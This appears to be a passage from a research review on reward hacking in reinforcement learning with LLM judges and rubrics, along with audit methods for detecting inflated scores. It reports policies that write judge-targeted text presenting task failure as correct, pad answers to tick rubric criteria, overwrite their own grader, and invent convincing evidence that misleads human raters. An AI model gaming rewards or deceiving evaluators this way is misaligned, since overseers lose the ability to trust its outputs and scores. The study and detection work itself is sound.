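The responses, however, showed that the policies had stopped doing what the user asked. They instead wrote text, aimed at the judge, that presented this failure as the correct response. The Llama policy did this consistently in the 100 examples Liu and colleagues inspected. The judge's prompt already included a rule to treat responses crafted to win a high score as very poor. The researchers rewrote the prompt several times to target this pattern, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

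The same responses also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from a baseline model. On creative writing, the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.6%, behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. A much larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 36.4%. On the benchmark's harder technical prompts, the policy scored 39.1%. Another Llama policy, trained against a judge that compares pairs of responses, scored 86.2% on those prompts, almost level with o3.

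For those technical prompts, Arena-Hard's instructions require GPT-4.1 to write its own answer before judging. This resembles the commit-first protocol in the previous section, except that the verdict doesn't depend on an exact match and GPT-4.1 can read both candidates throughout. Answering first was therefore not enough to protect GPT-4.1.

This result has limits. Policies that started from Qwen models scored lower on Arena-Hard. GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B both come from OpenAI, so we can't tell whether judges from other developers would have accepted the same text. Even so, a benchmark graded by a different model, with different prompts and a different scoring method, did not expose the problem.

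### Agreement on a fixed test set is a poor guide

Before training any policy, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 examples. A score of 100 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold scores by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, scores directly | 87.8 | Fell |
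| 14 billion, scores directly, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8 billion, reasons, never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4 billion, reasons, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8 billion, reasons, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose |

Gold scores fell in training with the 14-billion-parameter judge and rose with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, even though the 14-billion-parameter judge agreed more with the gold judge. The third and fourth judges had almost identical agreement but opposite outcomes. None of the five judges was a safe reward, because where gold scores rose, the responses ignored the task.

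Agreement is a poor guide for the same reason that an error rate measured before training goes out of date. The 738 examples came from the same collection as the judges' training data, and none came from a policy that had learned to exploit a judge's mistakes over hundreds of training steps. The last two rows also suggest why both judges failed together. A judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning may copy its weaknesses, so a policy that exploits one also exploits the other.

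*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) also found that a judge's accuracy does not always predict how useful it is for training. Judges that gave ratings trained better policies than judges that gave true-or-false verdicts, although the ratings were not consistently more accurate.

### How a rubric reward works

Many developers try to make judging more reliable by replacing one overall score with a rubric. The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

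| Criterion | Weight | Does the response do this? |
|---|---|---|
| Advises cooling the burn under running water | 5 | Yes |
| Explains when to see a doctor | 3 | No |
| Advises covering the burn | 2 | Yes |
| Recommends putting ice on the burn | −2 | No |

The response gets 5 and 2 points for the criteria it meets and 2 for avoiding the bad advice. That makes 9 points out of a possible 12, so its reward is 0.75.

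This reward can be wrong because of the judge or the rubric. If the response says only "take care of yourself" and the judge counts this as explaining when to see a doctor, the reward rises to 1, an error that a better judge would fix. But if the response also recommends butter, which is bad for burns, even a perfect judge would leave the reward at 0.75, because the rubric has no criterion about butter.

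### When the judge ticks criteria that aren't met

In the rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues described earlier, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the majority of the three frontier models on 24% of the science criteria before training. It wrongly accepted 19.8% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%, so it overstated the share of criteria that the responses met by about 15 points. GPT-OSS-120B overstated it by only 3 points.

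The weaker judge's errors then became more common during training. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response covered only some. In 35%, the judge credited something that the response had implied or left out. In the other 29%, the response was on the right topic but didn't make the specific claim. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three frontier models rejected rose by about 25 percentage points, whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

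Part of the improvement was real, judged by the frontier models' scores. In the run with the 7-billion-parameter policy, their score for its responses rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by the end of training at step 450.

GPT-OSS-120B did much better as the training judge, although Liu and colleagues' policies learned to exploit the same model. The rubrics or the length of training may explain the difference, but the two set-ups differ in too many ways to tell. The medical runs lasted about 475 steps, while the sudden rise in Liu and colleagues' experiment came after 700 to 1,000.

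In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a steeper decline on questions from outside the training data. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, as the gold judge. On HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical questions with rubrics written by doctors, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On ResearchQA, which covers academic questions, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

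If the gold judge were just stricter by a constant amount, its curve would be lower but wouldn't turn downwards. The curve could turn downwards if the gold judge became less accurate as the responses changed, so Yang and colleagues also examined the responses. Late in training, the responses were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and on science questions every response reached the length limit.

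### Which weaknesses a policy finds first

Real judges have many weaknesses at once, which makes it hard to trace which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore introduced one known weakness at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on a rubric score from Qwen3.5-27B and added 0.5 to the reward whenever a response had a particular feature, such as certain words or self-praise. They used the rubric score without the bonus to measure quality.

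They dated the start of exploitation to the step when the bonus was clearly inflating the reward and the feature had become common in high-scoring responses. The table also gives an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good responses than in bad ones. The last column shows the trained policy's score on a benchmark for the same kind of task.

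| Task | Rewarded feature | Exploitation began | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Specific words | Step 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Following instructions | A particular format | Step 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Health advice | Phrases of blessing | Step 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Health advice | Specific words | Step 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
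| Health advice | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

In both tasks, the policy first found the features that already tended to appear in good responses. A likely reason is that training on quality made these features more common, so the policy received the bonus more often. It took far longer to find features that seldom appeared in good responses, and in two further runs it never found them. A judge can therefore have an exploitable weakness even if the policy doesn't find it in the first few hundred steps, or in an entire run.

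Self-praise took longest to appear but did the most damage. Before training, the policy scored 31.7 on instructions and 42.8 on health. Training with the unbiased reward raised these scores to 33.3 and 47.4. Every planted weakness left the policy worse at following instructions than before training. On health advice, two of the three policies still improved slightly, but less than half as much as with the unbiased reward.

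Much of this did not show up in Arena-Hard scores, which come from a model judge. The policy that learned self-praise while training on instructions lost 8 points on the instruction benchmark, but its Arena-Hard score rose from 10.3 to 10.5.

### When the rubric leaves out what matters

Better judging can't fix a rubric that omits something important. To check for such omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy's responses before and after training with the stronger judge. The three frontier models judged both sets, once with the rubrics and once without. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubrics, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when they didn't.

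| Rating without a rubric (1 to 7) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

One possible cause is how the rubrics are weighted. About 90% of the weight is for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, and less than 9% is for avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could be wrong. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average response grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

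Longer responses also contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many inclusion criteria a response met. The policy may therefore have made more errors mainly because it wrote more.

The judges without rubrics were not neutral either, because they were instructed to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. This probably exaggerated their preference for the untrained policy. On HealthBench questions, where responses grew less in length, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Where a majority of the judges had a clear preference, they favoured the untrained policy 57% of the time. The loss of quality is therefore credible, but its size depends on how much a reader values brevity.

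A stronger training judge still made the decline smaller. By GPT-5.4's ratings, the overall decline on medical questions was 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. On science questions, the decline was 1.65 points with GPT-4o-mini and 0.31 with GPT-OSS-120B.

### When the rubric rewards a false answer

A rubric can also require a false claim, especially when a model writes it. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ImpossibleRubrics* with questions that ask for a conclusion the supplied documents can't support. One question asks for the exact probability that ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials of it for preventing infection and give no such probability, so an honest answer has to say that none can be derived. One criterion in a rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model gave full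 credit for "0.0%", though a lack of trials doesn't show that the drug never works. The judge applied the rubric as written, giving 100 to an answer designed to exploit it and 36 to the honest answer.

Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 such questions. Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and wrote the highest-scoring answer it could, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored that answer alongside an honest one. A rubric failed if the exploiting answer scored at least as high as the honest one and Opus 5, acting as a checker, found claims in the exploiting answer that the evidence didn't support. Failure rates ranged from 8% for rubrics by Opus 5 to 26% for those by GPT-5.4-mini.

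On 45 questions chosen because several rubrics had failed on them, failure rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on a prepared list of permitted and prohibited claims never failed on these questions, which shows that a good rubric was possible. Telling three of the models to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered their failure rates, but only to between 22% and 49%.

These rates depend heavily on the checker. When Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics and exploiting answers fixed and changed only the checker, the failure rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6-sol. The experiment also involved no training. An attacker that can read the rubric can see what it allows, but a policy that sees only rewards might take a long time to discover this, or might never discover it.

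### Changing the rubric during training

Yang and colleagues propose Rubric Dropout, which removes a random selection of criteria from each rubric at every training step. The judge scores all 16 responses to a prompt against the same shortened rubric, so their rewards remain comparable. The aim is to stop the policy from relying on a trick that satisfies one criterion.

On average, dropping criteria doesn't change which responses come out ahead, but it adds noise to their lead over the group. If each criterion has a probability *f* of being dropped, the variance of that lead is:

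*f*(1 − *f*) · Σ *w*² δ²

Here *w* is a criterion's weight, and δ is the response's result on it (1 or 0) minus the group's average. Suppose one response is ahead by 0.5 on a single criterion of weight 4, and another is ahead by 0.5 on each of four criteria of weight 1. Both lead by 2 under the full rubric, but the first has four times the variance. Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra variance slows the learning of single-criterion tricks, though they offer this as intuition rather than an established mechanism.

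Dropping about half the criteria raised Qwen3-8B's average gold score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. It barely changed the peak score, so the benefit came from a smaller decline afterwards. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 with the full rubric. Dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping nothing, perhaps because too few criteria were left to represent quality.

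The verdicts on individual criteria at step 600 show what changed. The last row is the training judge's false positive rate, taking the gold judge's verdicts as correct.

| | Medical, full rubric | Medical, half dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, by the training judge | 87.7% | 87.1% | 89.5% | 88.3% |
| Met, by the gold judge | 48.7% | 52.3% | 46.0% | 53.4% |
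| Accepted only by the training judge | 41.5% | 37.9% | 43.4% | 34.7% |
| Training judge's FPR | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The policy met more criteria with dropout, but the training judge still marked most of the unmet criteria as met. Its score therefore overstated the share of criteria met by about 35 percentage points in both subjects.

Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens the method. If three criteria express the same requirement, dropping each with probability one half removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria together, which removes the requirement half the time. This raised the gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across three model sizes and both subjects.

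Most of these comparisons use one run per setting, so the smaller gains could be chance. Only the 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions had two runs of each dropout method. Ordinary dropout gave gold scores of 26.2% and 23.1%, and dropping similar criteria together gave 25.1% and 25.9%, both between the two ordinary scores. The single run with the full rubric gave 23.2%. The 7-point gain on science with the 8-billion-parameter model is more convincing, because a separate run that dropped only about 30% of the criteria gained nearly as much, 6.4 points.

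### Stopping in time and repairing the rubric

Another option is to stop training before the decline, but the training judge's score can't show when to stop because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no other judge. The policy writes responses with the rubric in view, and a program measures how much less likely the policy would be to write the same responses without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the frontier models' score. In medical runs with three sizes of policy, stopping when the difference was smallest lost at most 0.13 points of the frontier models' score, while choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward lost 0.45 to 1.81 points. The signal is based on the rubric, so it can't detect a decline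 in anything the rubric omits.

Wang and colleagues built an agent that searches training logs for the moment when exploitation begins. It compares early and late responses but has no access to the bonus or the separate quality score. Its best version found the start in all six runs in the table above, with an average error of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six. Every run contained exploitation, so the test doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

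Developers can also correct the criteria before training starts, as *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes. This addresses omissions and false requirements, which neither dropout nor early stopping can fix, and developers could combine it with either.

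## How does a held-out check expose the inflation?

A held-out check exposes inflation by grading the same answers twice, once with the judge and once against a key that neither the judge nor the policy has seen. If the judge's pass rate rises during training while accuracy against the key stays level, the improvement isn't real. The check has to cover enough questions and be independent of the judge, and it becomes less reliable each time developers use it to choose which model to keep.

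### Running the audit

An audit has five steps:

1. Before training, reserve questions with known answers that don't appear in the training data.
2. Keep the answers out of the policy's prompt, the judge's prompt and the reward. In the programming experiments, Zhou ran an automatic check on every prompt to make sure that no test results had leaked to the judge.
3. Fix the judge, its prompt and cut-off, the policy's sampling settings, and the program that reads the final answers.
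4. At the start of training and at regular checkpoints, have the policy answer all the reserved questions, and record the judge's verdict and the key's verdict on each answer.
5. From these pairs of verdicts, calculate the pass rate, accuracy, FPR and discrimination.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* tracked this pattern by testing the policy on 200 held-out problems, every five steps at first and every ten steps later. When the 0.5-billion-parameter policy trained with Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% at the start to 91% at step 150, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

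Testing on new questions doesn't expose the inflation if the training judge is the only grader. Zhou's pass rates all come from test questions that the policy had never trained on, and they were still inflated because the judge was just as lenient on those questions.

Developers can also audit the training answers if they have an answer key and keep it out of the reward. Agnihotri and Kapoor did this with all 25,600 answers in each run, which let them test whether the judge's probabilities stayed calibrated as the policy changed. On average, the trained readout's probabilities differed from the observed share of correct answers by 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the ordinary readout.

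The four measurements together show what kind of change has taken place:

| What is happening | Pass rate | Accuracy | FPR | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Rises | Rises | Steady | Steady |
| Standing over-crediting | Above accuracy from the start | Steady | High but steady | Steady |
| Growing over-crediting | Rises | Steady or falling | Rises | Falls |

Real runs can combine these patterns. A rising FPR is ambiguous when accuracy is also rising, because a better policy may have stopped making obvious mistakes but still make subtle ones. A rising FPR is much stronger evidence of exploitation when the policy makes as many mistakes as before.

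### Settings that distort accuracy

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* found that accuracy on the training answers rose in 11 of 12 pairings of judge and policy. The policy wrote those answers by sampling each word at random from its predictions, while the main audit used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word. After 50 training steps with Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy had gained 23 points on held-out problems with random sampling, but only 3.5 points, within the margin of error, with greedy decoding. Training had mostly made its random answers more like its greedy ones. This helps anyone who samples at random, but it doesn't mean the policy can solve problems it couldn't solve before.

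The program that reads the answers can also distort the result. In one pairing, the policy stopped using the marker that introduces its final answer. The marker appeared in 73% to 95% of its training answers during the first 50 steps, but in at most 2% during the next 50. A program that required the marker would have reported a collapse in accuracy. The study avoided this by taking the last number when the marker was missing. Even so, of 300 answers that the judge had accepted and the program had marked wrong, the program had misread 17.

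### How many questions are enough?

The gap is an average over questions, so its uncertainty is easy to calculate. For each question, count an acceptance as 1 and a correct answer as 1, then subtract the second from the first. The result is +1 for a wrong answer that the judge accepts, −1 for a correct answer that it rejects, and 0 otherwise. The average over *n* questions is the gap, and its standard error is:

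√[ (share of +1s + share of −1s − gap²) / *n* ]

After self-play in Zhou's mildest run, the two shares were about 0.723 and 0.007, a gap of 0.716. For *n* questions, the standard error of that gap is therefore 0.466/√*n*. The 95% interval is about ±0.025 with 1,319 questions and ±0.08 with 128, so either sample is large enough to show that the gap is real.

Measuring the gap's growth takes more questions than measuring a single gap, because both the starting and final gaps are uncertain. If their errors are independent, the interval for the growth in this run is about ±0.04 with 1,319 questions and ±0.12 with 128. Growth of 0.21 would be detectable in either sample, but growth of 0.05 could be missed with 128 questions. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would take about 740 questions. Comparing the two checkpoints question by question usually narrows the interval further, because a question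 that is hard for one checkpoint tends to be hard for the other.

Gains in accuracy are often even smaller. Zhou audited the three longest self-play runs on 128 questions each. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.4 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points between runs. This result is consistent with no gain and with the 3-point gain from using an answer key in the same loop.

The false positive rate (FPR) is calculated only from wrong answers, so it is hard to measure precisely for an accurate policy. At an accuracy of 0.84, 128 questions yield only about 20 wrong answers, and an FPR of 0.54 would have a confidence interval of about ±0.22.

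Every checkpoint has to answer the same questions. Zhou's 128-question sample is easier than the full test set. A developer who measured the base policy on the full set and the trained policy on the sample would see accuracy rise from 0.209 to 0.299, although accuracy shows no real gain on either set.

These intervals cover only the uncertainty from sampling the audit questions. Inflation also varied between training runs that differed only in random seed, so even a very large audit of one run provides little information about inflation in another.

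### Correcting the judge's score instead

Developers with few labelled answers might prefer to correct the pass rate with the Rogan–Gladen formula. As the earlier calculation showed, the base policy's error rates would then turn the pass rate of 0.938 after self-play into an estimated accuracy of about 0.92, although the true accuracy was 0.20. A confidence interval wouldn't reveal the error. With the base policy's 1,319 answers as the labelled data, the method of Lee and colleagues gives an interval from about 0.84 to 1. It accounts for the limited number of labels but assumes that the error rates haven't changed. If the pass rate had risen above the old TPR of 0.964, the formula would have given an impossible accuracy above 1 and developers would have known that the rates were out of date, but a pass rate of 0.938 gives a plausible result.

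Re-estimating the rates from the new policy's answers removes the bias, but the new labels give a more precise estimate when used directly. If developers marked 200 answers from Zhou's mildest run after training, correcting the pass rate with those labels would give an interval of roughly ±0.7, while counting the correct answers among the 200 would give about ±0.06.

Lee and colleagues derive a condition under which correction is more precise than counting. A judge that recognises correct and wrong answers equally well must be right at least 85% of the time on each, a discrimination of about 0.71. Even then, correction is more precise only when accuracy is near 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences from Chatbot Arena met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on the AlpacaEval benchmark. Zhou's judge did not meet it even before training.

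Lee and colleagues also suggest estimating error rates separately for different kinds of answer, such as short and long ones. In the earlier example, separate rates for clumsy and tidy mistakes would stay accurate as the mix changed. But developers would have to know in advance which feature the policy will exploit, and even length did not change consistently, since answers became shorter in Zhou's Qwen runs and longer in the Gemma runs.

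A safeguard that takes less work is to test whether the old rates still hold. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes such a test for each new policy. In Zhou's case, a sample of 20 answers would have been enough, because the corrected accuracy of 0.92 implies about 18 correct answers, while the true number would be about four.

Developers can also track error rates throughout training. Cai and colleagues keep a running estimate of how often their checker rejects correct answers, based on recent disagreements with a second checker. Developers would need a trusted check on some accepted answers to track false positives the same way. Gupta and Joshi recommend that studies report both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, which would at least reveal a change like the one in self-play.

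### Choosing an independent check

A check kept out of the reward can still share the judge's weaknesses. It then accepts many of the same wrong answers and understates the inflation.

| Check | Independent of the judge? | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a key | Yes | Rejects correct answers in an unexpected form |
| Hidden tests | Yes | Accept programs with faults that the tests don't trigger |
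| Final state of the environment, such as a database | Yes, if the policy can't alter the check | Accepts the right state reached in the wrong way |
| Experts with no time limit | Mostly | Disagree on unclear cases |
| Human raters in a hurry | Partly | Accept convincing wrong answers |
| Another judge | Weakly | Accepts many of the same wrong answers |

Exact match can reject correct answers. According to the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, rule-based programs almost never accept a wrong mathematical answer, but they miss 7% to 14% of correct ones on average. On general science questions, they miss 42% to 65%. Tests, by contrast, can accept incorrect code. When researchers expanded the tests for HumanEval 80-fold, models' scores fell by as much as 19% to 29%. A check on the environment is useless if the policy can tamper with it. In one experiment where the policy could overwrite the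 program that graded it, 99.9% of its attempts eventually exploited this, and only 1.2% of its solutions were correct.

A policy can also learn to mislead people who judge its outputs in place of an LLM. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. The reward for answers came from a model trained either on careful ratings of similar answers or on general chat preferences. The reward for programs was based on whether they passed the two simplest tests. Human raters then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program, and their verdicts were not used in the reward. The true labels for answers came from people with no time limit, and those for programs came from full test suites.

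| Reward during training | Rise in human approval | Human FPR before | Human FPR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three cases. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so easier or harder questions can't explain the rise. The raters weren't making less effort either, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence. Wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests raters wrote, whereas before training they usually failed the first one.

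The raters were a held-out check, but they were not independent of the rewards. The reward models had learned from human judgements, and Wen and colleagues had chosen the two simple tests because raters tended to write similar ones. Training on true correctness instead made the models more accurate, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often. Spot checks by developers may therefore miss inflation when the reward is modelled on what people find convincing. The same problem arises when the check is another language model, since the gold judges accepted exploitative responses.

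### Inflated rewards without measurable harm

A model can be rewarded for wrong answers without becoming less capable. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this with programming tasks from MBPP, whose tests sometimes accept wrong programs. Zhang fixed the main hypothesis, the analysis and the largest acceptable loss before the experiment began.

Zhang trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO on 250 tasks for 400 steps. One version's reward came from the original tests, about three per task. The other's came from a different set, about 105 per task, from the extended benchmark MBPP+. Everything else was the same, and each version had five runs. Zhang tested both on 292 tasks that neither had trained on, using only the more thorough MBPP+ tests.

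On the training tasks, the version with the original, weaker tests earned 8.37 points more reward. On the new tasks, it scored 0.20 points lower (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). The upper limit on the loss was 0.75 points, within the margin of 1.5 that Zhang had set in advance. Judged by training rewards alone, the weaker tests would have seemed to produce a model that was much better at programming.

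The result doesn't prove that weak tests are harmless. Both versions improved by only about 2 to 3 points over the base model, so a loss of 0.75 points would be a substantial part of the gain. The models were also small and the tasks short.

A held-out check can exaggerate the inflation, because a program can fail the new tests without being wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests and failed the new ones, and found that 47.6% were definitely wrong (95% interval 36% to 61%). Many of the rest failed for other reasons, such as a faulty new test or an input that the task didn't allow.

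The share of rewards that went to these disputed programs stayed almost level, at 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. It didn't grow in 800-step runs with two other models either, though one was too small to rule out a moderate rise. The base models wrote the same kinds of wrong programs before training. These results suggest that training rewarded existing mistakes and didn't teach the policy to look for gaps in the tests.

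Judges may be riskier than weak tests because their weaknesses apply more widely. A program that exploits a missing test is of no use on another task. If a judge gives too much credit for a tidy explanation, the policy can use the same trick on every question. This difference would explain why false positives grew in Zhou's self-play but not in Zhang's experiment.

An audit therefore needs two comparisons. Developers can compare the reward with true accuracy to see whether they can trust the score, and compare accuracy with that of a run on a better reward to see how much the reward's errors reduced it. In Zhang's experiment, the score was inflated, but any loss of accuracy was too small to detect. When the 0.5-billion-parameter policy in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* trained against OLMo-2-1B, the judge accepted nearly every answer by step 150, and accuracy had fallen from 33% to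 2%.

Developers can also look for weak tests before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the base model and recorded how often programs that passed the original tests failed the new ones. This failure rate predicted where false rewards would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would have removed about half of the false rewards.

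### When the audit chooses the model

An audit stops being fully independent once developers use it to pick a checkpoint. Choosing the highest score favours checkpoints that happen to suit the reserved questions as well as those that are better. Suppose 16 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 0.20 and their errors are independent. On 128 questions, the highest-scoring one will appear about 6 points more accurate than it is. On 1,319 questions, the excess is about 2 points. Real checkpoints share some errors because they answer the same questions, which makes the excess smaller.

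*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* shows how choosing the best run and checkpoint can exaggerate the gain. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, one run of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy was 8.5 points above its starting accuracy at its best checkpoint. Averaged over all four runs with that judge, the gain never exceeded 3 points, and by step 150 accuracy was slightly lower than at the start.

Repeated selection adds to the bias. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and a program kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version on a fixed set of questions. The final score on those questions exceeded accuracy on 600 others by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Because the scores came from answer keys,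 a lenient judge did not cause this gap. The models changed their instructions and not their weights, but choosing between checkpoints creates the same kind of bias.

The simplest protection is to divide the reserved questions in two, using one part to monitor training and choose a checkpoint and the other for a single final measurement. The same split would also apply to Shafayat and colleagues' method of finding the best stopping point with a few labelled problems. Hu and Tang found that testing the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, although individual estimates of the gain were off by about 6 points. The final set therefore needs to be much larger than 64 questions if the expected gain is only a few points.

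Another option is to reveal less about the audit's results. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), which deals with the same bias in benchmarks, cites a method called the Ladder. The Ladder reports a new score only when it beats the previous best by a clear margin, so small differences due to chance can't guide the next choice.

An audit set can also stop being held out when developers use it to improve the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers tuned a judge to match expert labels, but it fit a subset of ten cases rather than human judgement in general. If developers keep revising a judge's prompt until the judge agrees with the reserved answers, its measured FPR will be too low, and they will need new questions to find the true rate.

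## Does giving the judge a reference answer solve the problem?

Giving the judge a reference answer makes it much more accurate when a question has one correct answer, but doesn't fully solve the problem. Judges sometimes ignore the reference, and the reference may leave out other correct answers. On tasks with many acceptable answers, a reference can make the judge worse. A policy can also learn to exploit a judge that is given references, so developers still need a held-out check.

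### Judging the same answers with and without a reference

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages. They first measured what each judge knew about the task, then varied whether the prompt contained a reference answer and where it appeared. Without a reference, the judges tended to accept wrong answers. Adding a reference changed up to 85% of their verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human annotations on a subset of the answers. Kranti and Vajjala recommend testing a judge on a sample with references before using that judge without references.

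Judges may be generous because they have nothing to compare a single response with. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges rate responses to 5,000 prompts and found that the ratings clustered near the top of the scale.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge throughout and changed only the information it was given. The test used 500 questions from HaluEval QA, each with one correct answer and one plausible false answer. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers that it rejects, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Discrimination is twice the balanced accuracy minus one.

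| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | Balanced accuracy | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.645 | 0.29 |
| The source text | 0.852 | 0.70 |
| A reference answer | 0.919 | 0.84 |
| Both | 0.903 | 0.81 |

Most of this improvement came from the judge accepting more correct answers. Without the reference or the source, it accepted 46% of correct answers and about 17% of wrong ones (the second figure is inferred from its balanced accuracy). With the reference, it accepted 96% of correct answers and 12% of wrong ones. This judge was prompted to look for errors, which may explain why it was too strict while Kranti and Vajjala's judges were too lenient. Kumar and colleagues also point out that a correct answer to these questions repeats the reference, which makes it easy to recognise.

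### When the reference is one acceptable answer among many

The result was very different for news summaries. Kumar and colleagues used FRANK, a data set of summaries in which people have marked factual errors, and gave the judge a human-written summary of each article as the reference. The judge assessed 632 sentences, about half of which contained errors.

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Correct sentences accepted | Wrong sentences accepted | Balanced accuracy |
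|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 7% | 0.565 |
| The reference summary | 15% | 5% | 0.552 |
| The article | 69% | 16% | 0.769 |
| The article and the reference summary | 30% | 7% | 0.618 |

Giving the judge only the reference summary did not help, and giving it the reference along with the article removed most of the article's benefit. Two good summaries can select different facts. If an article reports the cause of a fire and the number of people injured, the reference may mention only the injuries, and a judge that relies on it will find no support for a true sentence about the cause. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge relied on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than finding the right passage in an article, but they did not test this explanation. The experiment used one judge and one data set, although two repeats gave nearly the same scores.

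This judge mostly rejected correct sentences, so its mistakes would lower a pass rate. It would still be a poor reward, because its discrimination was only 0.10 when it had the reference summary alone. Training on its verdicts would probably favour summaries that choose the same facts as the reference.

For tasks like this, the source text is more useful than a reference and matters more than the choice of judge. Kumar and colleagues compared three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, on 1,100 claims from a collection of fact-checking data sets. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them.

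Even when a judge has the source text, its criticism doesn't always lead to better answers. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B revise its HaluEval answers once in response to a judge's criticism, then scored the revisions against the known answers. When the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash and saw the question but not the source text, accuracy fell by 3.7 points. It fell by 3.0 points when Llama was only told to revise, so the criticism may have done no additional harm. When Gemini had the source text, accuracy rose by 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, criticism based on the source text raised accuracy by 15.7 points.

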